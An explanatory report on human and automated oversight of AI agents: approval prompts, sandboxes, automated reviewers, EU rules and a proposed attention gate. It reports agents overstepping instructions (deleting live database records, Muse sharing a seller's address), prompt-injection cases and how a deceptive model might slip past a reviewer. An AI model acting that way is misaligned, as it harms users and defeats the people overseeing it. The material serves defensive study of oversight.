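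OpenAI used a similar control in Atlas, its web browser. OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas* states that the agent pauses on certain sites, such as those of financial institutions, to make sure the user is watching. When Atlas launched, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that the main defence against prompt injection seemed to be expecting the user to watch the agent carefully at all times. OpenAI's security chief publicly described the defences in more detail the next day.

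OpenAI warned in the 2025 system card that it might revisit watch mode as it developed other safeguards. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now says the agent is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work, which handles longer tasks.

### Approval prompts and standing permissions

An approval prompt stops the agent just before certain actions and asks the user to confirm them. To see what errors such prompts had to prevent, OpenAI gave its Operator agent 100 typical requests with no safeguards. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date, were harder to undo or potentially serious.

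OpenAI trained Operator to ask for the user's approval before finalising actions with outside effects, such as sending an email. On 607 test tasks, Operator asked 92% of the times it should have. ChatGPT agent later scored 91%, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. It scored 100% for financial transactions.

OpenAI estimated that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. Operator asked for confirmation in a very similar share of cases, so the estimate seems to assume that users catch nearly every mistake they are asked about. The 607 test tasks measured only whether Operator asked.

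For a prompt to protect the user, the agent must also wait for an answer. *ChatGPT Agent*, an entry in the AI Agent Index, notes that ChatGPT agent could in some cases continue after asking for feedback and getting none.

Frequent prompts are tiresome, so developers let users grant permissions that last. OpenAI says its coding agent, Codex, lets a user allow a website for one chat or permanently. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that when a company builds its own agent, any action that changes data needs human approval by default, but the builder can alter this.

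Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes for the company's browser agent:

- In manual mode, Claude asks the user before acting. In one version of the side panel, it can instead get approval for a whole plan and then ask again only before sensitive steps.
- In automatic mode, Claude checks each action for safety, blocks those it considers unsafe and asks the user when necessary. This is the default in the newer side panel.
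- In the third mode, Claude neither asks for routine approvals nor checks its actions automatically.

In all three, Claude needs explicit permission to change permission settings or enter potentially sensitive information into a website. Anthropic also prohibits it from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting files, even with the user's permission.

A standing permission can cover more than the user had in mind. In September 2026 Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, used Meta's personal agent Muse to handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price with a buyer, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that someone was coming (Sood, 2026, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*). Robb was out, so the buyer waited about 20 minutes and left with nothing.

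It was unclear at first whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026) later reported Robb's explanation that a standing setting for Marketplace messages had let Muse arrange the visit, though he had expected it to ask for approval again first. Replying to a buyer is usually harmless, but the same permission let Muse give out a home address. A setting based on the type of action applies equally to both messages unless something also checks what they contain.

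### Passwords, payments and blocked sites

Developers use other controls to limit what an agent can do with the user's accounts and money. With ChatGPT agent, the user took over the remote browser to type a password, and OpenAI captured no screenshots in the meantime. ChatGPT Work has a similar browser on a computer in the cloud, but uses a sign-in form instead. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the steps:

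1. ChatGPT reaches a sign-in page and pauses.
2. A separate AI model checks the request for signs of phishing or deception.
3. The user can inspect the website, then types the password and any security code into the form.
4. The form sends the password directly to the remote browser, so the model never sees it.
5. ChatGPT continues the task in the signed-in account.

The user has to be present to sign in, but possibly only once. The browser stays signed in until the session expires, so later tasks can use the account without asking for the password again. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the session cookie alone is enough to enter the account, without the password or the second factor. Users can clear the cookie in the settings.

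In November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for payments, initially for US subscribers to its Pro plan. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves it with a check such as a fingerprint or Face ID (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). The payment network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one.

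A fingerprint is good evidence that the right person approved the purchase, but much weaker evidence that they read the total. Muse also requires a separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

OpenAI expects that users will eventually hand purchases over to the agent entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. These limits would apply even if the user never checked what the agent bought. A cap of $50 a week, for example, would keep the agent from wasting more than that, though it would not make the agent's purchases any more sensible.

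Websites can also refuse an agent that has the user's full approval. United Airlines said in November that it would block agents from booking tickets, and Amazon stops them from buying on its site. OpenAI and Anthropic also let organisations block particular sites.

### Sandboxes and automated reviewers

By default, Codex works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that contains an agent's actions. It can read files, edit a chosen folder and run commands on the computer within the sandbox's limits, but it needs approval for anything outside them. In *Auto-review*, a mode released in April 2026, a second AI agent approves or refuses these requests.

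*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so there were three interruptions instead of 720.

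Meta gives each Muse user a separate computer in the cloud. Sheasha (2026) explains in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that Meta designed the system to assume that the agent may be under attack. The agent runs in an isolated part of the computer and never receives the user's real credentials. Separate models outside that part inspect the main model's inputs and outputs. A component called Sentinel controls all the agent's contact with the outside world, and the agent can't override it.

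In December 2025, Google described the safeguards for its Gemini agent in Chrome. The agent asks before it visits sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. Before making a purchase or sending a message, it is supposed to ask for permission or let the user complete the step. A second model checks whether each planned action serves the user's request. This model receives no raw web content, which makes it harder for a malicious page to influence the check.

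| | Purchases | Passwords | Automated check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work, cloud browser | Asks before each one | User types them into a form hidden from the model | Checks sign-in requests for phishing; can also check new sites |
| Claude in Chrome | Prohibited | Asks before entering sensitive information | Reviews every action in automatic mode |
| Gemini in Chrome (December 2025) | Asks, or leaves the last step to the user | Asks before using a saved password, which the model cannot see | Compares each planned action with the user's request |
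| Muse | Asks before each one | Agent cannot see real credentials | Inspects the model's inputs and outputs; controls outside contact |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes in unusual detail an automated reviewer for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In auto mode, the agent reads files and edits the current project without review, because those actions are harmless or easy to reverse. For most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, a model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The model then reconsiders any action it flagged, using step-by-step reasoning.

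The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to influence the reviewer's decision. If the reviewer denies three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision to the user.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

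| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overstepping actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| With the second look | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look cut false alarms from about 850 to 40 in every 10,000 ordinary actions, but let more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from a small sample, about nine of the 52 cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up proposed code changes does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite their history. Anthropic described auto mode as an improvement for people who had switched approvals off, but arguably a step backwards for those who checked every action carefully.

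OpenAI's reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped and 99.3% of the main kinds of prompt injection. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. They also do not expect it to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because the model could make a harmful request look innocent or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

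Two outside firms have also tested Anthropic's reviewer, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the reviewer with artificial examples, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's equivalent mode.

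The second test provides little evidence about the reviewer, because only 0.09% of the attacks worked on the Claude models without one. Anthropic commissioned the test, which used neither company's own browser safeguards. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

### Agents that work while the user is away

OpenAI did not let ChatGPT Work's cloud browser use sites that required a password until 25 August 2026, when it added a sign-in form. The browser can now continue working on a signed-in site after the user leaves the conversation, closes the computer or turns off the phone. It pauses only when it needs the user to provide information, sign in or confirm an action.

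This reverses the rule behind watch mode. In 2025, OpenAI treated signing in to an email account as a reason to require the user to stay. In 2026, the agent can keep using the account after the user leaves. OpenAI describes no equivalent of watch mode in its guide to the cloud browser, but advises users to check confirmation requests and results, and to stop the task if ChatGPT opens the wrong site.

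On 29 September OpenAI announced personal agents called Dots. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that they are always on and each have their own cloud computer. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* says they can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems. Meta's Muse, which launched three weeks earlier, also works in the background. Sheasha admits that letting Muse run unattended during Meta's own trials "didn't always work out as planned".

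Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans from 14 August, and announced in October that it would do the same in most Claude apps. Anthropic reports that business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes. Auto mode may not account for all of that increase, because teams that were already productive may have adopted it sooner.

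Letting an agent work unattended makes sense if the user's supervision was adding little. A developer cannot leave an agent running overnight if it stops every few minutes for permission to open a web page. But the remaining prompts become harder to answer well when the user isn't watching. Someone asked by phone to approve a booking change, three hours into a task they haven't followed, has to rely on the agent's summary or go back through its work to see why the agent proposed it.

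### What users approve in practice

Developers' usage data cover large numbers of real users but don't show how carefully people read before they clicked. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%. When Claude presented a plan instead of a single action, users rejected 39% of the plans.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but it could also mean that almost every request was harmless. When dangerous requests are rare, careful and careless users have nearly the same approval rate. If five of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, a user who rejects only those five approves 99.5%, and a user who accepts everything without reading approves 100%.

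The gap in rejection rates between plans and single actions is more informative, though it too has an innocent explanation, since people who want the work done differently may reject even a safe plan. Still, the users who rejected two in five plans were evidently willing to say no when they had something substantial to judge.

Users' settings are stronger evidence that people want fewer prompts. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some commands automatically. Nearly all of those rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found similarly broad rules among a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff, and argue that too many prompts can make users less safe by leading them to remove the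 checks.

An Anthropic study of Claude Code from early 2026, reported by The Decoder, found that experienced users gave the agent more autonomy but also interrupted it more often. New users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. These experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent between the user's messages.

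These two trends are compatible. Someone who approves each action in advance has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. So experienced users may be supervising differently rather than less. But the data do not show how many interruptions stopped something harmful, or how many harmful actions nobody interrupted. Experienced users may also take on different work.

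Anthropic also examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. An AI model graded the harm in each session. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The comparison cannot show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose their own mode and unflagged sessions were excluded.

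### An experiment with planted commands

To find out whether people catch dangerous actions, researchers have to know which actions are dangerous. Anthropic therefore ran a controlled study with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research company. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The computer never ran the command, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated reviewer. The table shows how often users and the reviewer caught them. The figures for commands that both caught or both missed are calculated from the totals Anthropic published.

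| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the automated reviewer caught 89.0%. Adding the testers as a backup would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%, because they caught six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed.

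Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. That decline fits the older experiments on automation complacency. But most of the problem was there from the start, since testers missed about five in six commands even early in a session.

The result also casts doubt on OpenAI's estimate for Operator. If the agent asks 92% of the time and the user catches 13.6% of the mistakes, the prompts prevent

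0.92 × 0.136 = 0.125

or about one mistake in eight, far below the estimated 90%. Operator's users might well have done better than the testers, since a wrong name on an email is easier to spot than a dangerous line of code. But the benefit of a prompt always depends on both numbers, and OpenAI's tests measured only the first.

The experiment may understate how well people review, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, and these commands were meant to be obvious.

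The comparison with the automated reviewer needs more caution. Anthropic designed the study, chose the commands and sells the reviewer that did better. It also does not report how many harmless commands each side rejected in the study, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate in Anthropic's earlier test suggests that its reviewer rarely blocks harmless commands, but that test used different data. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

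### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets requirements for human oversight that apply only to "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for purposes listed in the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and migration. They also include AI in products that already need safety approval from an outside body, such as certain machinery and medical devices.

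Most shopping or coding agents therefore fall outside Article 14. Coverage depends more on an agent's purpose than on its technology, so an agent that ranked job applicants would normally be covered, even if the same model also booked restaurants.

The company that supplies a high-risk system has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

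- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

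These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the law in July. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Article 14 does not require a system to measure whether the overseer is paying attention, and it sets no minimum for how many errors people must catch. A supplier could provide clear instructions, an approval prompt and a stop button, and still find that reviewers miss most of the dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did. Once the duties apply, regulators and courts will have to decide whether such oversight counts as "effective".

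## Designing an attention and context gate for an AI agent

An attention gate makes an agent's ability to act depend on evidence that the user is paying attention. Carmakers have used such gates for about a decade with mixed results. Most agents have only approval prompts that people tend to click through. A better gate would combine stronger evidence of attention with firm limits on where the agent can act. This proposal is inferred from experience with driving automation and from separate studies of agents, none of which tested the full combination.

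### Matching the parts

A click on an approval prompt is the closest match for steering torque. Both are easy to measure but show only that someone is there. This match, like the others in the table, is an analogy, not a research finding.

| In the car | In the agent | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Torque on the steering wheel | A click on "approve", an open tab, a moving mouse | The user clicks without reading |
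| Gaze at the windshield | Time spent on the request, scrolling, opening the evidence | The user reads without understanding |
| Braking for a hazard | Rejecting a harmful request | The user catches familiar hazards and misses new ones |
| Geofence and speed limit | Limits on sites, files, recipients and spending | The agent does harm inside the limits |
| Slow-down and lockout | Holding the action, withdrawing standing permissions | The user moves to a tool without a gate |

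*Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on delegating work to agents, points out that someone can approve or reject an agent's output without understanding any of it, which makes the approval prompt "a checkpoint, not a comprehension requirement".

Reading behaviour has the same limits as gaze. On the test track described earlier, drivers crashed into obstacles they were looking at. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed them.

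### Where the comparison fails

A car that stops on a highway is a hazard, but an agent can usually wait without endangering anyone. Its gate can therefore be much stricter than a car's and hold every doubtful action until the user responds. However, an agent that stops halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both of them wrong, and a plane reservation on hold may expire. For such tasks, the designer has to choose the stopping points in advance.

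Agents also act faster than people can read. A driver who sees the car drifting may have a second or two to correct it, but an agent can delete a folder before the user has read its name. OpenAI's watch mode had this weakness, so the gate has to hold the action before it runs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent asks only after an irreversible action, the user has been notified but has no control.

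A driver has to sit in the car anyway, but an agent is useful largely because its user can leave. Requiring continuous attention, as Level 2 driving does, would remove most of that benefit. An agent may also work for hours alongside several others. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) argues that one supervisor cannot review every decision of a fleet of agents, so the supervisor has to ration attention. It makes more sense to ask for full attention at a few moments and none in between.

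The biggest difference from driving may be that an agent's hazard is often not visible in any one place, whereas a driver can see a stopped car through the windshield. *SEAM* (2026) tests agents on tasks in which each page looks harmless and only the combination is dangerous, such as booking a 40 °C session for a group that includes someone who should not attend. Annotators who saw single pages flagged 2 of 144 from the harmful versions and 3 of 144 from the harmless ones. A user could therefore read the final booking page with full attention and have no reason to object.

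People supervising an AI agent may also face an attacker who has made the hazard look harmless, which rarely happens to drivers. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a résumé could skew the agent's hiring advice. Only 8.6% of participants noticed that anything was wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes research in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them reassuring summaries.

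### Autonomy levels and operating domains for agents

Researchers have already borrowed two ideas from driving. The first is a scale of levels. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five by the role the user plays, much as SAE defines its levels by the role of the driver:

1. As an operator, the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any time.
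3. As a consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
5. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

The numbers do not match SAE's. An SAE Level 2 driver watches while the machine acts without asking, like an observer, but can take over at any moment, like a collaborator. This awkward mixture may help explain why drivers find the role hard.

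Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from what the agent is able to do. An agent with only a calculator can safely run unattended all day, while one with access to email and files may need to check in often. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same distinction to regulated work and describes high autonomy as acceptable, even under strict rules, if the agent cannot alter any official record. Limiting an agent's powers can therefore reduce how much attention it needs from the user.

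Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates. A developer would give an outside body a working agent and evidence that it behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body would test the agent and certify the highest level at which it may run with a particular set of tools in a particular environment. Adding a tool that can change a database would require a new certificate. To find the right level, testers would first run the agent alone, then add more help from a user until it reached a target success rate.

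Such a test shows how much help the agent needs, but the certificate also depends on users giving that help properly. An agent certified for use with an approver can be unsafe if the approver rubber-stamps its requests, a problem Feng and colleagues list among their open questions.

The second borrowed idea is the operational design domain. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) defines one for agents as a certified set of conditions that covers what is permitted as well as what is feasible. A hospital robot may be able to get through a crowded corridor but not be allowed in it at certain hours. If part of a plan falls outside the domain, the software keeps only the part inside it. For example, the robot may continue through a poorly lit corridor below a set speed.

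That graded response resembles slowing a car in a work zone instead of switching the automation off. As with Tesla's cameras, the main open problem is that conditions can drift away from those under which the domain was certified, and the check itself may then be unreliable.

### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

Designing a gate for an agent starts with deciding which actions deserve a person's attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common sequence of checks that blocks forbidden actions, lets low-risk ones through, and sends the rest to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo it.

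Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide reversibility into five classes. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Class | Can the user recover? | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing changes | Reading a file | Act |
| R1 | Yes, exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Nearly, at a known and limited cost | Making a booking with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
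| R3 | Only with outside help or open-ended effort | Changing who can access an account | Ask each time |
| R4 | No | Sending a confidential file to an outsider | Never without explicit approval |

An undo button does not guarantee recovery. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited a different paragraph, and restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. A more careful merge removed only the agent's edit, but had to stop for a person when the agent and the colleague had changed the same line. After a browser tab was closed, text typed into a simple form came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari unless the page had saved it.

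Reversibility is also a poor guide to severity. An agent that orders 40 laptops by mistake may be able to return them all, but the purchase could still empty the account for a week. A cautious designer would rate harm and reversibility separately and apply the stricter of the two resulting policies.

People will disagree about the ratings. Sufi reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance, matching the draft classification for only 75 and rating 67 higher. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had an AI model label 125 agent actions while playing three kinds of reviewer. The cautious reviewer called 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. The gate therefore needs a rule for doubtful cases. The checking model in *Magentic-UI* (2025), a prototype for supervising agents, has instructions to require approval when unsure. That is sensible for rare actions, but if doubt is common, users will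 again get too many approval prompts.

### Setting the context limits

The next step is to limit where the agent can act, whether or not anyone is watching. A user might allow three shopping sites, one folder, known contacts and $50 a week. Software outside the agent has to enforce these limits, because a malicious web page could persuade the agent to ignore an instruction. The gate then applies a test much like the one for cars:

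action may run = inside the limits AND (low harm and easy to undo OR user approved this exact action)

Even an attentive user can't give on-the-spot approval for an action outside the limits. Changing the limits should be a separate step, so that a tired user does not widen them by clicking through one more prompt.

A fixed list of sites and recipients misses some risky combinations of actions. Reading a payroll file may be fine, and so may sending a message, but sending a message just after reading the file warrants a check. Waghmare and Sufi built a guard that tracks whether the agent has read data. Once the agent has done so, any action that could send data out needs approval unless the destination is on a list.

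A replay of 2,158 recorded agent runs tested when the guard would have asked for approval. In 29 runs, the action that carried out a successful attack could be identified. The guard would have stopped all 29 of these actions for approval, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that separates reading from writing. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked 1,904 times, nine more than the simpler rule. Tracking context therefore added very few prompts, but it did not reduce the total, and both rules asked more than 1.5 times per harmless run. All 11 extra catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, and the runs came from a single, older model.

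### Choosing evidence of attention

The remaining actions need a person, and the gate's designer has to define what counts as enough attention. The designer should review the prompt before measuring the user's attention, because attention to a poor prompt achieves little.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's instruction.

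They asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, using one of four prompts.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

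Most of the improvement came from giving people more of the relevant facts. Arranging the facts around the consequence seemed to help further, but after adjustment the difference could be anywhere from 20 points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. Half of the requests were harmful, so the volunteers had far more reason to be suspicious than a normal user. The results still suggest that a developer should improve the prompt before adding sensors, because the first prompt left out the evidence and an eye tracker would only confirm that people had read it carefully.

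*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people miss small but important errors in a long display of an agent's steps, so showing more detail is not always better.

Gaze tracking is also possible on a computer. *GAZEAIDE* (2026) records which lines of code a developer has looked at and can highlight them for review, but the paper does not claim that this improves reviews. Research on visual search gives some reason to doubt that it would. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which an eye tracker showed people the areas they had not yet looked at. The feedback did not make their searches more thorough or reduce the number of targets they missed.

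How people use the evidence is more informative. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), an agent read existing reviews but failed to use them to filter out old ones before updating a spreadsheet. Only 1 of the 10 participants who looked just at the output assessed the agent's work correctly, while 17 of the 23 who checked the output against another source did. Participants chose how to check, so the second group may have done better simply because they were more careful. But a gate can encourage the comparison by showing the instruction and the result side by side.

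For the few most serious actions, the gate could ask for something the user can supply only by looking, such as typing the amount of a payment or picking the right recipient from three names. This proposal is based on analogy and would need testing. It resembles the "strategic friction", or deliberate effort at the point of decision, that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They suggest, for example, having people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Based on their experiment with compromised agents, Li and colleagues add that a warning should interrupt people but take little effort to check.

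### Responding when attention lapses

If the user does not answer, the agent should hold the action and continue with work that is easy to undo. It should never treat silence as approval. If a delay would cause problems, the user can choose a fallback beforehand, such as letting a reservation expire.

How long an approval lasts matters as much as its form. Ford's five-second timer restarted after a forward glance of 0.2 seconds. Letting one click unlock an email account for the rest of the day would be a similar mistake in an agent. An approval should cover one exact action and lapse if the file, recipient or amount changes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests checking that approvals work this way and that a rejection blocks every route to the same result.

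A user who approves everything in two seconds presents a different problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports interviews with software practitioners who described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Their lapses came from habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving. Because a lockout is a poor remedy for habit, it would be more useful to hold the remaining requests until after a break, group related ones, or send them to somebody else.

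### Logging and testing for missed detections

For each gated action, the log should record what the user saw, how long the decision took, what the agent then did, and whether anyone later had to undo it. The software that carries out the action should write this record, since the agent's own account may be wrong. These logs will help reviewers find some mistakes, but not harmful approvals that nobody noticed.

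To estimate how many harmful requests people miss, somebody has to plant fake ones, as Anthropic did. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many airports routinely insert pictures of weapons into scans of real bags, to keep screeners alert and to identify those who miss too many. An agent's gate could likewise occasionally show a request that breaks the user's instructions, cancel it whatever the user decides, and then reveal the test.

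One test says very little. If the true catch rate is 80%, measuring it to within 10 percentage points takes about 60 tests:

0.8 × 0.2 × (1.96 ÷ 0.1)² ≈ 61

At one test a day, that takes two months for a single user. A company with a thousand users could get a reliable average within a day, without scoring anyone individually.

Planted tests may also make people better at catching real problems. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter that appeared in only 10% of displays. Mixing 50 extra displays that contained the letter into 250 normal ones, with feedback after each, improved detection in the normal displays without significantly increasing false alarms. But the benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. By analogy, planting emails addressed to the wrong person would not help people notice an overly broad permission. *Comparing Breast Screening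 Protocols* also found that planted cases did no better than having two people read each scan. The stronger reason to plant tests is therefore to measure the catch rate.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and one of them is harmful. If the user reviews all 200 and catches 30% of the harm, 0.7 harmful actions get through each day. Now suppose the gate sends only ten actions to the user. Those ten carry 80% of the harm, and because there are so few, the user catches 80% of it:

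harm getting through = 1 − (share of harm in gated actions × share caught)

1 − (0.8 × 0.8) = 0.36

The gate roughly halves the harm that gets through, while the user reviews a twentieth as many actions. These numbers are all invented, and the advantage depends on them.

| Assumption | Review all 200 | Review the ten gated actions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Gated actions carry only 50% of the harm | 0.70 | 0.60 |
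| User catches only 50% of the gated harm | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Gated actions carry 60% and the user catches 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| User catches 13.6% when reviewing everything and 17% when reviewing ten | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The gate is better only if the product of the two shares exceeds the catch rate for reviewing everything. Moderately overestimating both shares is enough to lose the advantage.

The last row uses the overall and early-session catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands. If a lighter workload improves the catch rate by no more than the difference between those two, the gate is no safer than reviewing everything. The prompts therefore have to be easier to judge as well as fewer.

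The improvement may be larger, because harmful actions make up 8% of the ten but only 0.5% of all 200, and people find common targets more easily than rare ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. But 8% is still rare, and in one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more than half of the targets that appeared 10% of the time. Combining several people's judgements raised the miss rate, evidently because the majority was usually wrong. If users of the gate did equally badly, at least 0.60 harmful actions would get through.

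A 2026 simulation also suggests that reviewing less can be safer. Turan assumed a reviewer who is perfect for the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a floor of 20%. When the agent sent every action for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of its actions. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, which Turan did not measure in people. Two-thirds of the actions in the test were also dangerous. The simulation therefore shows that the trade-off is possible, but not how much review is best for a real user.

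The time savings are more certain. At the 16 seconds that Hossain and colleagues measured for a short prompt, 200 reviews take about 54 minutes a day. Ten reviews with the fuller prompt, at 33 seconds each, take less than six minutes. The time saved could justify a gate even if it were no safer.

### Whether to rely on attention at all

A gate that depends on human attention has to compete with automated safeguards. Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 17% of the actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. If it checked all 200 actions in the example and missed the same share, it would let through an average of 0.17 harmful actions a day, less than half as many as the human gate lets through. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it would also block about one harmless action a day.

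Adding the human gate behind the automated reviewer might cut the figure from 0.17 to 0.06, but only if people and software missed different things. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught little of what the software missed. At that rate, the gate would cut the figure only to 0.16.

By these calculations, automated review is better for anything that software can recognise as dangerous. People are more useful for judging what the user agreed to, which Anthropic's reviewer did badly. The gate could therefore ask "Did you want the auditor to receive the raw invoices?" and leave software to check whether the code is safe.

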